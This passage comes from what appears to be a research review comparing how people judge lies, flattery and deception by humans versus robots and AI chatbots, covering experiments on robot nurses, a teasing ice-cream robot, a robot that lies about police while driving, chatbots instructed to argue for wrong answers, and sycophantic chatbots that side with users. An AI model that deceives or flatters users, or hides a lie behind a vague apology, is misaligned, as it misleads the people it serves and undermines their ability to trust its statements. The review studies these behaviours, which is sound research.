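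| Act | Version of the story | Human's lead in approval (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing medication | Basic story | 0.97 |
| Forcing medication | Nurse is competent | 0.58 |
| Forcing medication | Nurse is incompetent | 0.68 |
| Forcing medication | Patient lives | 0.56 |
| Forcing medication | Patient dies the next day | 0.70 |
| Turning off life support, patient in a coma | English-speaking participants | 0.76 |
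| Turning off life support, patient in a coma | Czech participants | 0.52 |
| Turning off life support, patient in a coma | Doctor is competent | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Removing a respirator, patient conscious and asking to die | Basic story | 0.29 (not significant) |

The nursing experiments ruled out several simple explanations. Participants judged the robot more harshly even when the story described it as precise and admired by its colleagues, so they were not merely assuming that it was bad at its job. They did so whether or not the patient later died of an unrelated illness. In the last experiment, either a human doctor or an AI gave the order, and participants again disapproved more of the robot nurse that obeyed than of the human nurse who did. The paper reports this gap as 1.44 points, but the test statistic fits a gap about half as large, so the figure probably adds together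 the results for the two doctors.

Competence seemed to matter more in the life-support experiments. When the story described both doctors as highly competent, the human's lead over the robot for turning off life support shrank to 0.15 points. But the human now had a lead of 0.47 points for keeping it on, a decision for which earlier experiments had found no lead. The asymmetry therefore moved from one decision to the other.

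Laakasuo and colleagues also tested whether involving a human in the decision helped. Participants preferred a human adviser paired with a human decision-maker to any pair that included an AI, by 0.57 points in a Finnish sample and 0.77 points in an English-speaking one. In a later experiment, participants approved less of turning off life support when an AI was either the adviser or the decision-maker.

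Another experiment varied how easily the AI doctor could explain its method and how accurate its past predictions had been. Participants approved slightly more of the explainable AI, by 0.21 points, and an extra 12 percentage points of accuracy would have made up for a method that was hard to explain. Because every doctor in this experiment was an AI, the results show what people like in an AI doctor but are only weak evidence of why they prefer a human one.

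Across four ways of treating a conscious patient who asked to die, participants approved of the human doctor more than the machine, by an average of 0.43 points. The gap was significant for every treatment except removing the respirator, and the main analysis did not find that its size depended on the treatment. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the asymmetry disappeared in active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection or the removal of a respirator at the patient's request. A patient's request may reduce the asymmetry, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

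The researchers call their studies exploratory because none of their hypotheses held up consistently. In the University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, Laakasuo says it is still a "scientific mystery" which decisions people judge differently when a machine makes them. People sometimes judge the human more harshly. Kneer cites dilemmas in which they thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four.

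Differences in stakes and in measurement could also explain why people seem relaxed about machines that lie but strict about machines that make medical decisions. A guest who is turned away from a manager's office loses very little. The medical experiments measured general approval of a decision with six to ten questions, while Kneer asked one question about blame. An experiment that compared a human doctor and an AI doctor telling the same medical lie, with serious consequences, would help to separate these explanations.

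Forced medication resembles many kind lies in that both override a person's wishes for that person's own good. Lupoli and his co-authors found that people resented paternalistic lies partly because such lies violated their autonomy. If people particularly dislike being overruled by machines, they should object more when an AI hides a diagnosis from a patient who wants to know it than when a human does. The difference should be smaller if the patient has asked for comfort. This is only a prediction, and forcing medication on someone is a much cruder imposition than telling them a reassuring lie.

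### Who is blamed

People can disapprove more of a machine's act and still hold the machine less responsible for it. *Can robots have morals?*, a University of Helsinki press release about the nursing experiments, reports that when the patient died during the night, participants held the human nurse more responsible than the robot, although nothing in the story connected the nurse's decision with the death.

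Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about the forced-medication story. Two-thirds held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible but adamant that the robot was not. When they imagined a human nurse, about half said the nurse was responsible. Some residents thought forced medication would be worse from a human, because a human would know what they were doing. Others preferred a human because they could ask for an explanation, and one man said he trusted another person more because that person was "a mammal like me".

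This seems to contradict Kneer's finding that people blame a lying robot as much as a lying human. But Kneer asked only how much blame Ken deserved, so participants who thought the hotel or the manufacturer was at fault could not say so and may have blamed Ken instead.

A similar problem affects the finding that beneficiaries seem less responsible when an AI deceives for them. In the AI versions, Sarkadi and colleagues also asked how responsible the developers were, which they couldn't ask about a human deceiver. Participants could give each party any score, but those with an extra party to blame may still have given the others lower scores. Asking about the human deceiver's trainer or manager would have made the comparison fairer.

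Still, other evidence is consistent with this. Kneer cites experiments he ran with Michael Stuart in which people blamed humans less for harm done through an AI. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments, with over 8,000 participants, in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to an AI. The summary covers people's behavior rather than whom they blame, but people who expect to escape blame have less reason to stay honest.

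A kind lie benefits the person deceived, which changes who might be blamed. Nobody is likely to blame Maria, which leaves the people who built the machine or put it to work. However, most participants in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* named only the robot as deceptive in her case. They might also name those people if the lie benefited a business too.

### Why people might hold machines to a different standard

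For kind lies, the most important possibility is that people doubt a machine can mean well. In the money games, kind liars seemed warm mainly because of their motive. If people think an AI has no feelings for the listener, a kind lie could damage its perceived integrity without making it seem warmer.

Kneer measured whether people think a machine intends to deceive, but none of these experiments measured whether people think a deceiving machine intends to help. Some indirect evidence suggests they would doubt that it does. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found that people saw artificial agents as less likeable than humans and attributed much less agency to them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of advice on military dilemmas, one participant wrote that a robot adviser "does not know moral correctness". An experiment described in PsyPost's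 *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* found that a warmer conversational style alone did not make a chatbot seem more capable of moral emotions.

Some of this doubt may extend to people who use AI to be kind. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people think they can learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labeled as AI-assisted.

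Doubts about motive could also lead people to judge the machine more favorably. A friend who praises a bad poem might be trying to avoid an awkward conversation, a motive a chatbot would not have. People who see no selfish motive in the machine might more readily believe that it lied for the poet's sake, though no experiment has tested this.

Researchers have measured doubts about machines' competence only in medical decisions, with mixed results. The competent robots in the stories used in those studies worked with great precision, but telling a kind lie depends more on judging how the listener would take the truth. People might trust a chatbot to judge a poem and still doubt that it can tell how the poet would react to an honest opinion.

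People may also be suspicious of a machine because of the company behind it. Falsely praising a poem might keep a customer, so people may be judging the company's motives as much as the chatbot's behavior. None of these experiments compared the same machine with and without a company that gained from its deception. In the stories Sarkadi and colleagues used, though, the human and AI deceivers worked for the same beneficiaries, and participants judged the two alike. If people judge a chatbot more harshly than a friend, part of the reason may be that no company gains from the friend's lie.

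Sarkadi and colleagues think a deceiver's role explains why they found no asymmetry, since people expect a marketing expert to promote products. They could not test this because all their stories were set at work. A recognized job does not always remove the asymmetry, since it also appeared with the robot nurse and the robot doctor. For chatbots, it may matter more whether people use the system to find facts or for company. A comforting falsehood seems a worse failure in a system used to find facts, but there is no direct comparison of the two.

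Finally, none of the experiments varied how many people receive the lie, and Sarkadi and colleagues mention large-scale deception as something their design left out. A friend's false praise reaches one poet, while a chatbot might give the same praise to millions. People may see a machine's lie as a policy rather than an exception. Jensen and colleagues found that observers distrusted people who decided case by case whether to tell the truth, mainly because they feared harmful lies. That fear could be greater for a system that makes the decision for everyone. An experiment could easily include a sentence saying how many people receive the same answer.

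### The missing experiment

Cantarero and Białek's story about a badly cooked dish would be a good starting point for a direct test. A student at a cookery school could ask either a human tutor or the school's AI tutor for an opinion on the dish. The tutor could praise it falsely, criticize it bluntly, or tell the truth tactfully. Giving both tutors the same job and employer would prevent participants from comparing a friend with a company's product.

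The story would have to say that the tutor judged the dish bad but praised it to spare the student's feelings. Otherwise, participants might take the AI's praise for an error or a sales technique. The researchers should also ask participants whether the tutor lied and whether it was trying to help. Some people will probably refuse to believe that the AI was trying to help even when the story says so, and the number who do would be an interesting result.

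Experiments on prosocial lies need to score warmth and integrity separately, because a lie that raised warmth and lowered integrity might leave a combined score unchanged. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses a single scale of moral trust that asks whether an AI is truthful, has integrity, is considerate and has goodwill, which is reasonable for a general measure of trust. The chatbot experiment reported by PsyPost scored benevolence and integrity separately, so people can be asked about both in a machine.

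The honest tutors are essential because people may like the human better whatever the two tutors say. For warmth, the asymmetry in how people react to the lie would be:

(lying human − honest human) − (lying AI − honest AI)

Suppose the lie raises the human's warmth rating from 4.0 to 5.0 and the AI's from 3.0 to 3.2. The asymmetry is the difference between the two increases, 0.8 points. Comparing only the two liars would give 1.8 points, but 1.0 of that is the gap that exists without the lie. The same calculation for integrity would show whether lying lowers the AI's rating more than the human's.

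An 80% chance of detecting an interaction like this, with an asymmetry of 0.3 standard deviations, would require about 350 people in each of the six groups, or 2,100 in total. The largest of the life-support experiments had 1,154 people in its analysis. Dropping the tactful truth would reduce the number of people needed, but it would bring back the artificial choice between a kind lie and a blunt truth.

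The experiment should also measure trust in what the tutor says next, for example by letting participants pay to check its opinion of a second dish. Participants should also say which tutor they would choose for their own cooking, since people do not always choose the person they rate as most moral.

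## Live experiments: trust in a robot or chatbot after people learn it misled them

In a live experiment, participants deal with the deceptive machine themselves, so researchers can record how they behave towards it as well as what they say about it. But telling participants a serious lie, such as one about their health, would be unethical. Rogers and colleagues presented their dilemmas about robot deception as written stories partly for ethical reasons. Live experiments therefore mostly involve small deceptions, few of which are kind lies.

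### The shortage of kind lies

In their review, Esposito and colleagues found only 16 experiments, published from 2010 to 2023, that measured how a robot's deception affected the people it deceived. Of the 2,663 participants, 1,565 took part in a single study. Three of the other studies had only 14 participants each.

In several of the experiments, the deception benefited the robot. One robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors, and another blamed its human partner for its own mistakes. The experiment closest to false praise of a poem was by Shim and Arkin (2016). In it, 34 people with an average age of 69 did a mental and a physical task at the same time, and a robot responded with a gesture of happy surprise even if they had given several wrong answers. The researchers measured participants' performance and workload and asked what they thought of the feedback and whether such deception was acceptable,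 but did not measure trust.

Vázquez and colleagues (2011) collected ratings of honesty and reliability from 24 students who played a whack-a-mole game with a robot. The robot secretly awarded close rounds to whoever had lost the most. The students were not supposed to notice, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people react when they discover a kind deception. The favor also took a win away from another player.

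People often approve of such favors in stories. When Rogers and colleagues asked 82 people about a robot playing a game with an older adult, 39% gave reasons why the robot could always let the person win, and another 32% said it depended on the circumstances. It would be useful to know how many older adults agree after learning that the robot lost on purpose.

### A robot that teases people with ice cream

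Turkish ice cream sellers often tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and pulling it away several times before handing it over. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that does the same with a model cone. The robot bounced the cone from side to side, twisted it away from the person's hand, swung it through wide arcs and waved it out of reach before finally offering it.

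The researchers recruited 91 volunteers but analyzed data from only 90 because of an equipment failure. Each volunteer received the cone once with the tricks and once without, in random order. The researchers did not mention any deception beforehand.

| Rating | Effect of the tricks | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
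| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in a rating that the type of handover explains, leaving aside variation due to other factors in the analysis. Researchers conventionally call 0.14 or more a large effect, so all of these effects except the one on competence were large. People enjoyed the tricks but trusted the robot less, so measuring only enjoyment would not have shown the harm to trust.

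The drop in the robot's benevolence is more consistent with the results of the money games than it first appears. In those games, kind liars seemed warmer than selfish truth-tellers but had no clear advantage in warmth over equally generous ones. The robot gave people the cone with or without the tricks, so its honest version is comparable to a generous truth-teller, not a selfish one.

The tricks are still a poor substitute for a kind lie, because the robot says nothing false and people discover each feint within moments. The tricks are meant to amuse people, not to spare them something painful, and they also make people look clumsy. Participants felt much less competent when the robot teased them (partial η² = 0.62). A human seller can soften this with a smile or conversation, but the robot arm could not, which may be one reason it seemed less benevolent. The study had no human seller for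 comparison.

It is also unclear how much of the lost trust was due to deception. The tricks involved fast, unpredictable movements close to people's hands, which could make a robot seem unsafe and unreliable even if it had announced them in advance. Repeating the experiment with an announcement would help separate the effect of the deception from that of the movements.

Halving or doubling the length of the tricks made no detectable difference to any of the ratings. Participants who saw the longest version said they would pay more for ice cream served with tricks ($9.87) than without them ($4.59), but the other two groups showed no significant difference. The price difference in the first group may be noise, because one of the other groups offered $8.06 for the plain handover, which was the same for everyone.

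### When a robot apologizes for lying

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) tested a spoken lie in *Lying About Lying*. In a driving scenario, 20 participants in person and 341 online had to rush a friend to the hospital. A robot assistant falsely said it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. At the end, the robot gave one of five responses. Three admitted the deception: a plain apology, an emotional apology, and an apology explaining that the robot had feared the participant would drive recklessly. In the fourth, it said sorry without admitting the lie, and in the fifth it did not apologize.

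None of the apologies fully restored trust. A bare "I'm sorry" worked best. Among the apologies that admitted the lie, the one with an explanation worked best.

The bare apology probably worked because participants assumed that the robot's sensors had made a mistake. If so, the apology repaired trust by leaving them with a second false belief. The emotional apology was also misleading, since the robot felt no regret, and Esposito and colleagues count its pretended emotions as a further deception.

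They also classify the original lie as neither beneficial nor harmful to the driver. This is debatable, because the robot explained that it lied to prevent a crash, which would make the lie a paternalistic prosocial one. But only participants who heard the explanation learned of this motive, and they might reasonably have thought that saving their friend was worth some speeding. Explanations also did little to help the human liars in the experiments by Lupoli and his co-authors.

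*What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?* (Rogers, 2024), a dissertation on robots that lie to benefit others, argues that a robot that learns social behavior from humans may also learn to lie when people would expect it to. Designers would then have to decide what the robot should say when someone catches it lying. The driving study suggests that a response that hides the lie may protect trust best, which is a good reason not to judge apologies only by how much trust they restore.

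Most other research on repairing trust in robots concerns errors and broken commitments rather than lies. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a 2026 study of robot failures, cites earlier work in which an apology combined with an explanation was among the most effective repairs. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored the robot's perceived integrity. However, the robot in that experiment kept violating people's trust, and they had little time to recover it.

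Trust in a machine is likely to become harder to repair with each kind lie it tells. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate, and that a robot that breaks a promise to improve loses more trust than one that used a simpler repair. A chatbot that apologized for praising a bad poem, promised to be honest and then praised the next bad poem might lose more trust than if it had promised nothing.

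In Jelínek and Fischer's *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), people played a guessing game with a small humanoid robot for a chocolate. Partway through, the robot became mean or started playing against its human teammate. Moral trust in the robot fell significantly, but trust in its performance did not (p = 0.07). Overall trust rose again after the robot apologized and behaved well. Technical problems left only 14 of the 24 participants in the analysis. All of them saw both the apology and the good behavior, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the apology made any difference. The experiment also did not test a prosocial lie, because the robot's betrayal was neither a lie nor kind.

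### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for assigned answers as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make things up. These falsehoods were not meant kindly either.

Students first answered 30 difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot and could change their answers. For the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Only some students found out the correct answer after each conversation.

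The table shows how many students adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, this was a question the student had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot's answer there was always wrong.

| Experiment | Chatbot previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
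|---|---|---|---|
| 1: correct answers shown (123 students) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: correct answers not shown (128 students) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: correct answers shown | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: correct answers not shown | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to trust the unreliable chatbot less, but many still followed it. In the first experiment, 61% of students accepted its fifth answer after seeing it get four in a row wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so a student who noticed that a chatbot was always wrong could find the correct answer by choosing the opposite.

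When students did not have the correct answers, the chatbot's record made no significant difference to whether they followed it. In the second experiment, students rated the always-wrong chatbot as being wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. This is a good reason to run live experiments, since a scenario study would have measured only the ratings.

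Students also had trouble telling errors from deceit. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong chatbot rated the chance that it was mistaken at 5.7 out of 7 and the chance that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The researchers revealed the instruction only after these ratings, so the results show how people respond to a chatbot they know is wrong, not one they know has lied. The students' uncertainty fits the driving study, where an apology that could pass for an admission of error worked best.

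A fourth experiment compared chatbot advisers with human ones. Students followed the chatbots' advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65% of the time, and a good record helped the chatbots more than the humans. People were therefore not generally reluctant to trust a machine's advice. But the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well, so the result does not show that people hold machines to a lower standard of honesty.

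Kind lies are probably harder to detect than wrong answers about physics. A poet has no correct answer to check a chatbot's praise against, and users may not recognize flattery. If people rarely discover such lies, the loss of integrity-based trust seen with human liars may seldom occur with chatbots, even though what chatbots say deserves less trust.

### Showing people the AI's reasoning

People can also discover a deception by reading the machine's reasoning. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 290 Americans talk to AI agents whose goals partly conflicted with theirs. They also ran 2,000 conversations in which a language model played the human. Two of the five scenarios were job negotiations. In the other three, the AI had reasons both to lie and to be truthful. It could withhold information to sell a product, hide its professional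 interests to make a useful connection, or play down travel restrictions to prevent public panic.

The agents sometimes showed users part of their reasoning. In the sales and travel scenarios, this made users rate the AI as less truthful, although a language model that scored the same conversations rated it as more truthful. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the visible reasoning drew attention to the AI's conflicting goals. If so, an AI that reveals a motive to deceive can lose users' trust even when its statements become more honest.

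Simulated users were not a reliable substitute for real ones. In the sales scenario, visible reasoning lowered the language model's truthfulness scores with simulated users but raised them with real ones. In the job negotiations, personality had the most influence in the simulations, while the AI's characteristics mattered most to real people.

These findings are tentative. Each scenario had 58 human participants divided among five versions of the AI, or about 12 people per version. The statistical method estimated the strength of each effect but did not test its significance. Participants had a single conversation of at most 20 turns, so the study cannot show how trust changes over months of use.

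None of the three deceptions was clearly a kind lie. The one about travel restrictions comes closest, because preventing panic might benefit the public. But a traveler needs to know about restrictions, so most people would probably reject the lie under Levine's rule.

Visible reasoning could have a different effect when the motive is kind, because it would reveal the motive along with the lie. To test this, researchers could have a chatbot praise participants' weak poems and show half of the participants its reasoning, which would state that the poem is weak and that the praise is meant to spare their feelings. They could then ask how warm and honest the chatbot seemed, and see whether participants relied on its opinion of their next poem.

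## Studies of chatbot users: ratings of agreeable answers and stated wishes for honesty

Live experiments can show how people react once they know that a machine has misled them. But someone who gets false praise from a chatbot at home usually doesn't find out that it is false, and judges the answer without knowing this. Several studies have collected ratings under those conditions, and others have asked people what they want from AI in general. People give high ratings to answers that agree with them, but say they want the truth.

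### Answers that take the user's side

Myra Cheng and colleagues released *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in October 2025. They first measured how often chatbots side with their users by comparing 11 language models' answers to about 3,000 requests for personal advice with answers from Reddit users and advice columnists. Most answers neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved of the user's behavior. Among those that did one or the other, the humans approved in 39% of cases and the models in 77% to 94%. Counting all answers, the humans clearly approved in 12% and GPT-5 in 39%. Newer models may behave differently.

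Two experiments then tested how people respond to such approval. In the first, 804 people each read one of four stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each story. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants imagined that they were the poster and read an AI's answer. Half of the answers agreed with the forum, and half said that the poster had done nothing wrong. Each answer was also either impersonal or friendly.

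In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the AI to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified for some participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the others. Both versions had to be polite and empathic.

The table shows how much the average rating changed when the AI took the user's side. The two trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. "Performance trust" is confidence that the AI is capable and dependable.

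| Rating | Stories, impersonal answer | Stories, friendly answer | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.63 | +0.22 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the AI again | +0.82 | +0.26 | +0.61 |
| Performance trust | +0.46 | +0.09 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.59 | −0.02 | +0.45 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.08 | +2.00 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.55 | −0.49 |

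(The figures for friendly answers come from adding two coefficients in the regression results.)

People liked the AI better when it took their side, but afterwards they were less inclined to apologize or make amends. Siding with a user who was at fault is not very kind, since they may lose a friend as a result. People's willingness to make amends fell less in the live chats, where they knew the other person and could weigh the AI's opinion against their own memories.

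When the answers were friendly, taking users' side earned no more moral trust than criticizing them, although a rough calculation puts the uncertainty at about 0.4 points either way. The paper's abstract gives this result too little attention, saying simply that participants trusted the sycophantic AI more. A friendly tone raised moral trust in the critical answer by about 0.4 points but not in the approving one. The friendly criticism of the expectant father opened by saying that honesty was important between friends, explained why the timing was hard on his sister-in-law, and ended with some reassurance. This answer was close to the tactful truth that the money games and most of the stories about human liars left out.

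This result needs to be replicated. The difference between the two styles was statistically significant for moral trust and for the intention to use the AI again, but not for quality or performance trust. The live chats also had the opposite result. People trusted the critical AI less than the one that took their side, even though the critical AI was polite and empathic there too. People may accept gentle criticism of a stranger on Reddit more easily than gentle criticism of themselves.

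### Why flattery can raise moral trust

In the money games, people who knew that someone had told kind lies became less willing to take that person's word. Here, flattery raised a measure of trust that includes truthfulness and integrity. The most likely reason is that these participants did not know the AI was flattering them, so they had no lie to hold against it. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues revealed the AI's instructions only after participants had given all their ratings.

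Participants' written comments are consistent with this. About 7% of those who had talked to the flattering AI described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had talked to the critical one. The comments are weak evidence because most people in both groups did not mention the subject, but they don't suggest that flattered users were more suspicious. Cheng and colleagues expect preferences to shift once people can see the sycophancy, as they do when someone learns that a confidant's praise was insincere. They did not test this, because no group learned about the instructions before rating the AI.

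The single moral trust scale probably also contributed, because it combines warmth with integrity. An AI that supports the user could raise its average score by seeming considerate, even if its truthfulness rating fell a little.

Some users may also have had good reason to trust the flattering AI more. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, and the critical AI had to condemn the user whatever the story. Many of these users had probably done little wrong, so they would have rightly seen its criticism as unfair. The live experiment therefore compares a bias in the user's favor with a bias against the user and can't show how people would have rated an even-handed AI.

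The flattering version was the more realistic of the two. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both models sided with users nearly as often as the flattering version did.

### An accurate assistant that people like less

An ordinary chatbot makes a better standard of comparison, and Naveed and Fain (2026) included one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They gave one no special instructions, instructed an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, and instructed two sycophantic versions to validate the user, one gently and the other at almost any cost.

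Naveed and Fain gave each version factual questions and repeatedly challenged its answers. They then had 200 people use one of the versions to discuss three policy proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the conversations on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Lead over objective version in respect | Lead over objective version in satisfaction |
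|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The "respect" rating measured how respectfully the AI had treated the participant's opinion. Participants also trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, by 0.52 points. They were happier with an assistant that abandons nearly every correct answer under pressure than with one that keeps most of them.

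But the participants never saw it abandon a correct answer. The accuracy figures come from a separate test, and the ratings come from conversations about policies on which reasonable people disagree, so nobody in the study chose a pleasant falsehood over an unpleasant fact. Naveed and Fain also say that their results do not show that people knowingly prefer incorrect answers.

They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of disagreement and tone. The objective version was instructed to be respectful, but also to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise, and point out flaws in the user's reasoning even when the user had not asked. A person who talked like that about the four-day week would irritate many people who were willing to hear the other side.

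Participants rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, so a company that wanted to please its users would have gained little from making this model more flattering. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage. The ordinary version was also very agreeable already. On three sets of test questions where 50% would mean neutrality, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

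Naveed and Fain also ran a variant of the test in which a chatbot gives feedback on the same poem with and without being told that the user wrote it. They pooled results for poems, written arguments and mathematical work, and excluded ties. When the user claimed to be the author, the ordinary version of the chatbot gave more positive feedback in 79.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. The figure for the objective version was 64.4%, so instructions to be accurate reduced the favoritism without removing it. When users said instead that they really liked the work, the ordinary version gave more positive feedback in 94.7% of comparisons.

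A further 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbors, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader rated the revised emails about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale overall. Final quality did not differ significantly between the versions, even though the objective version gave honest criticism and its users added more text, about 15 words compared with 7 to 9 for the others.

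This is weaker evidence against honest feedback than it seems. All four versions, including the strongly sycophantic one, also had instructions to identify problems in the draft, which limited how much they could flatter. The emails were also short and simple, so even a blunt critic may have had little to add.

### A wrong answer or no answer

People sometimes have to choose between a possibly false answer and an admission of ignorance. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans an AI's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. Some answers were correct, and the researchers had deliberately made others false. In four of the five groups, the AI refused to answer two or four of the questions, with or without a reason such as conflicting information.

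| Response | Satisfaction (1–5) | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.7–3.8 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Wrong answer | 3.0–3.1 | 3.1–3.2 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 of 18 questions | 1.9 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 of 18 questions | 1.4 | not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | not asked |

Participants were much more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though, as Nahar and colleagues emphasize, they recognized the wrong answers as less accurate. This does not necessarily mean they knew the answers were false. They rated them slightly above the middle of the accuracy scale, about as one would expect from people who were unsure. An answer that may well be right is more useful than no answer, particularly when nothing depends on it. The experiment shows that people like definite answers, but it provides little evidence about whether they would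 accept one they knew to be false.

It also shows that people can rate a single answer differently from the system that gave it. Participants disliked individual refusals, but the AI's overall score was between 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 whether or not it had refused, with no significant difference between the groups. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the AI that never refused. They also saw less difference in accuracy between correct and wrong answers, so their satisfaction is an especially poor guide to what would serve them.

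At the end, the same participants rated statements about refusals in general. The statement that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information averaged 4.12 out of 5, and the statement that it is reassuring when an AI acknowledges its limits averaged 3.72. Nahar and colleagues mark both items as reverse-scored but do not say whether they calculated the averages before or after reversing the scores. If they calculated them after, the averages would mean that most people disagreed with the statements. It is much more likely that most people agreed, since participants were neutral (3.03) about whether they would rather have some answer than none.

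On that reading, people who rated their satisfaction with refusals between 1 and 2 points also thought that refusing was the right policy. These judgments are compatible because satisfaction ratings measure disappointment but not approval. A person who asks a question and hears "I don't know" may be disappointed not to get an answer and still be glad that the other person didn't guess.

### Users who have noticed misleading answers

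In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and believed that it had given them deceptive answers. They also interviewed 12 of these people. The researchers take the term "banal deception" from Natale. It occurs when a system presents poor information in a way that people naturally tend to believe, and it requires no intention to deceive.

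Participants most often complained that answers were too simple (54%) or out of date (47%). Factual errors had come up for 40% of participants, and invented stories for 16%. The categories did not include flattery, and few of these answers would count as lies by the test in the first section. One interviewee described asking for leading figures in marketing and receiving a list that mixed real people with invented ones.

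Afterwards, 54.1% of participants went on using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. These figures probably understate how many people stop, because anyone who had quit more than six months earlier could not take part. Continued use also does not necessarily mean approval. Most of the interviewees who discussed checking said they decided whether to verify an answer based on how much depended on it, which is a sensible way to use a handy but sometimes wrong source. Eight of the 12 had reduced their use of ChatGPT for the type of task where it had misled them.

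Nine interviewees said ChatGPT could not deceive intentionally because it lacks consciousness. One, an engineer, said it had not lied to him: "I take it as incompetence." In the survey, half the participants held the designers responsible for misleading answers, and 21% held ChatGPT responsible.

A poet who discovered that a chatbot's praise was undeserved might judge the chatbot just as charitably, if they attributed the praise to bad taste. But they might react quite differently if they learned that the chatbot had judged the poem bad and said the opposite. Zhan and colleagues asked about mistakes, so their results cannot show how users would feel about this kind of lie.

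### What people say they want

In an international survey, people describing in their own words what they wanted from AI mentioned truth more often than anything else (Coelho and Hale, 2026, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*). They meant different things by truth. Some wanted the AI to gather all the available facts, and others wanted it to present every side and leave the conclusion to them. One respondent asked for impartiality because powerful countries have so much influence.

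Some respondents also wanted kindness, asking for an AI that is considerate of people's feelings, understands emotional cues or answers with affection. An open-ended question doesn't make people choose between honesty and kindness, and the two usually don't conflict, since a tactful truth satisfies both. The answers therefore do not show what people would want when the truth is bound to hurt. Most of the meanings of truth that Coelho and Hale describe also concern facts and public controversies, and a person who wants accurate news from an AI may not have thought about whether it should be frank about their poetry.

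A more direct question would describe the conflict, for example: "You show an AI assistant something you have made. It judges the work to be poor and expects you to be upset. What should it say?" The possible answers could be that the work is poor, that it has specific faults but also some strengths, or that it is good. Respondents should also be able to say that it depends, and on what. The question should come in two versions, one about work the person can still improve and one about finished work, because this distinction strongly affects how people judge human liars.

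Even a well-worded survey would share a weakness with the cooking study: honesty is the respectable answer, and it costs nothing to give.

### From ratings to wishes

Hardly any of the participants in these studies knew that an answer was flattering or false when they rated it. Their favorable ratings therefore don't show that people want flattery even when they say they want honesty, because nobody can choose to be misled without knowing that it is happening.

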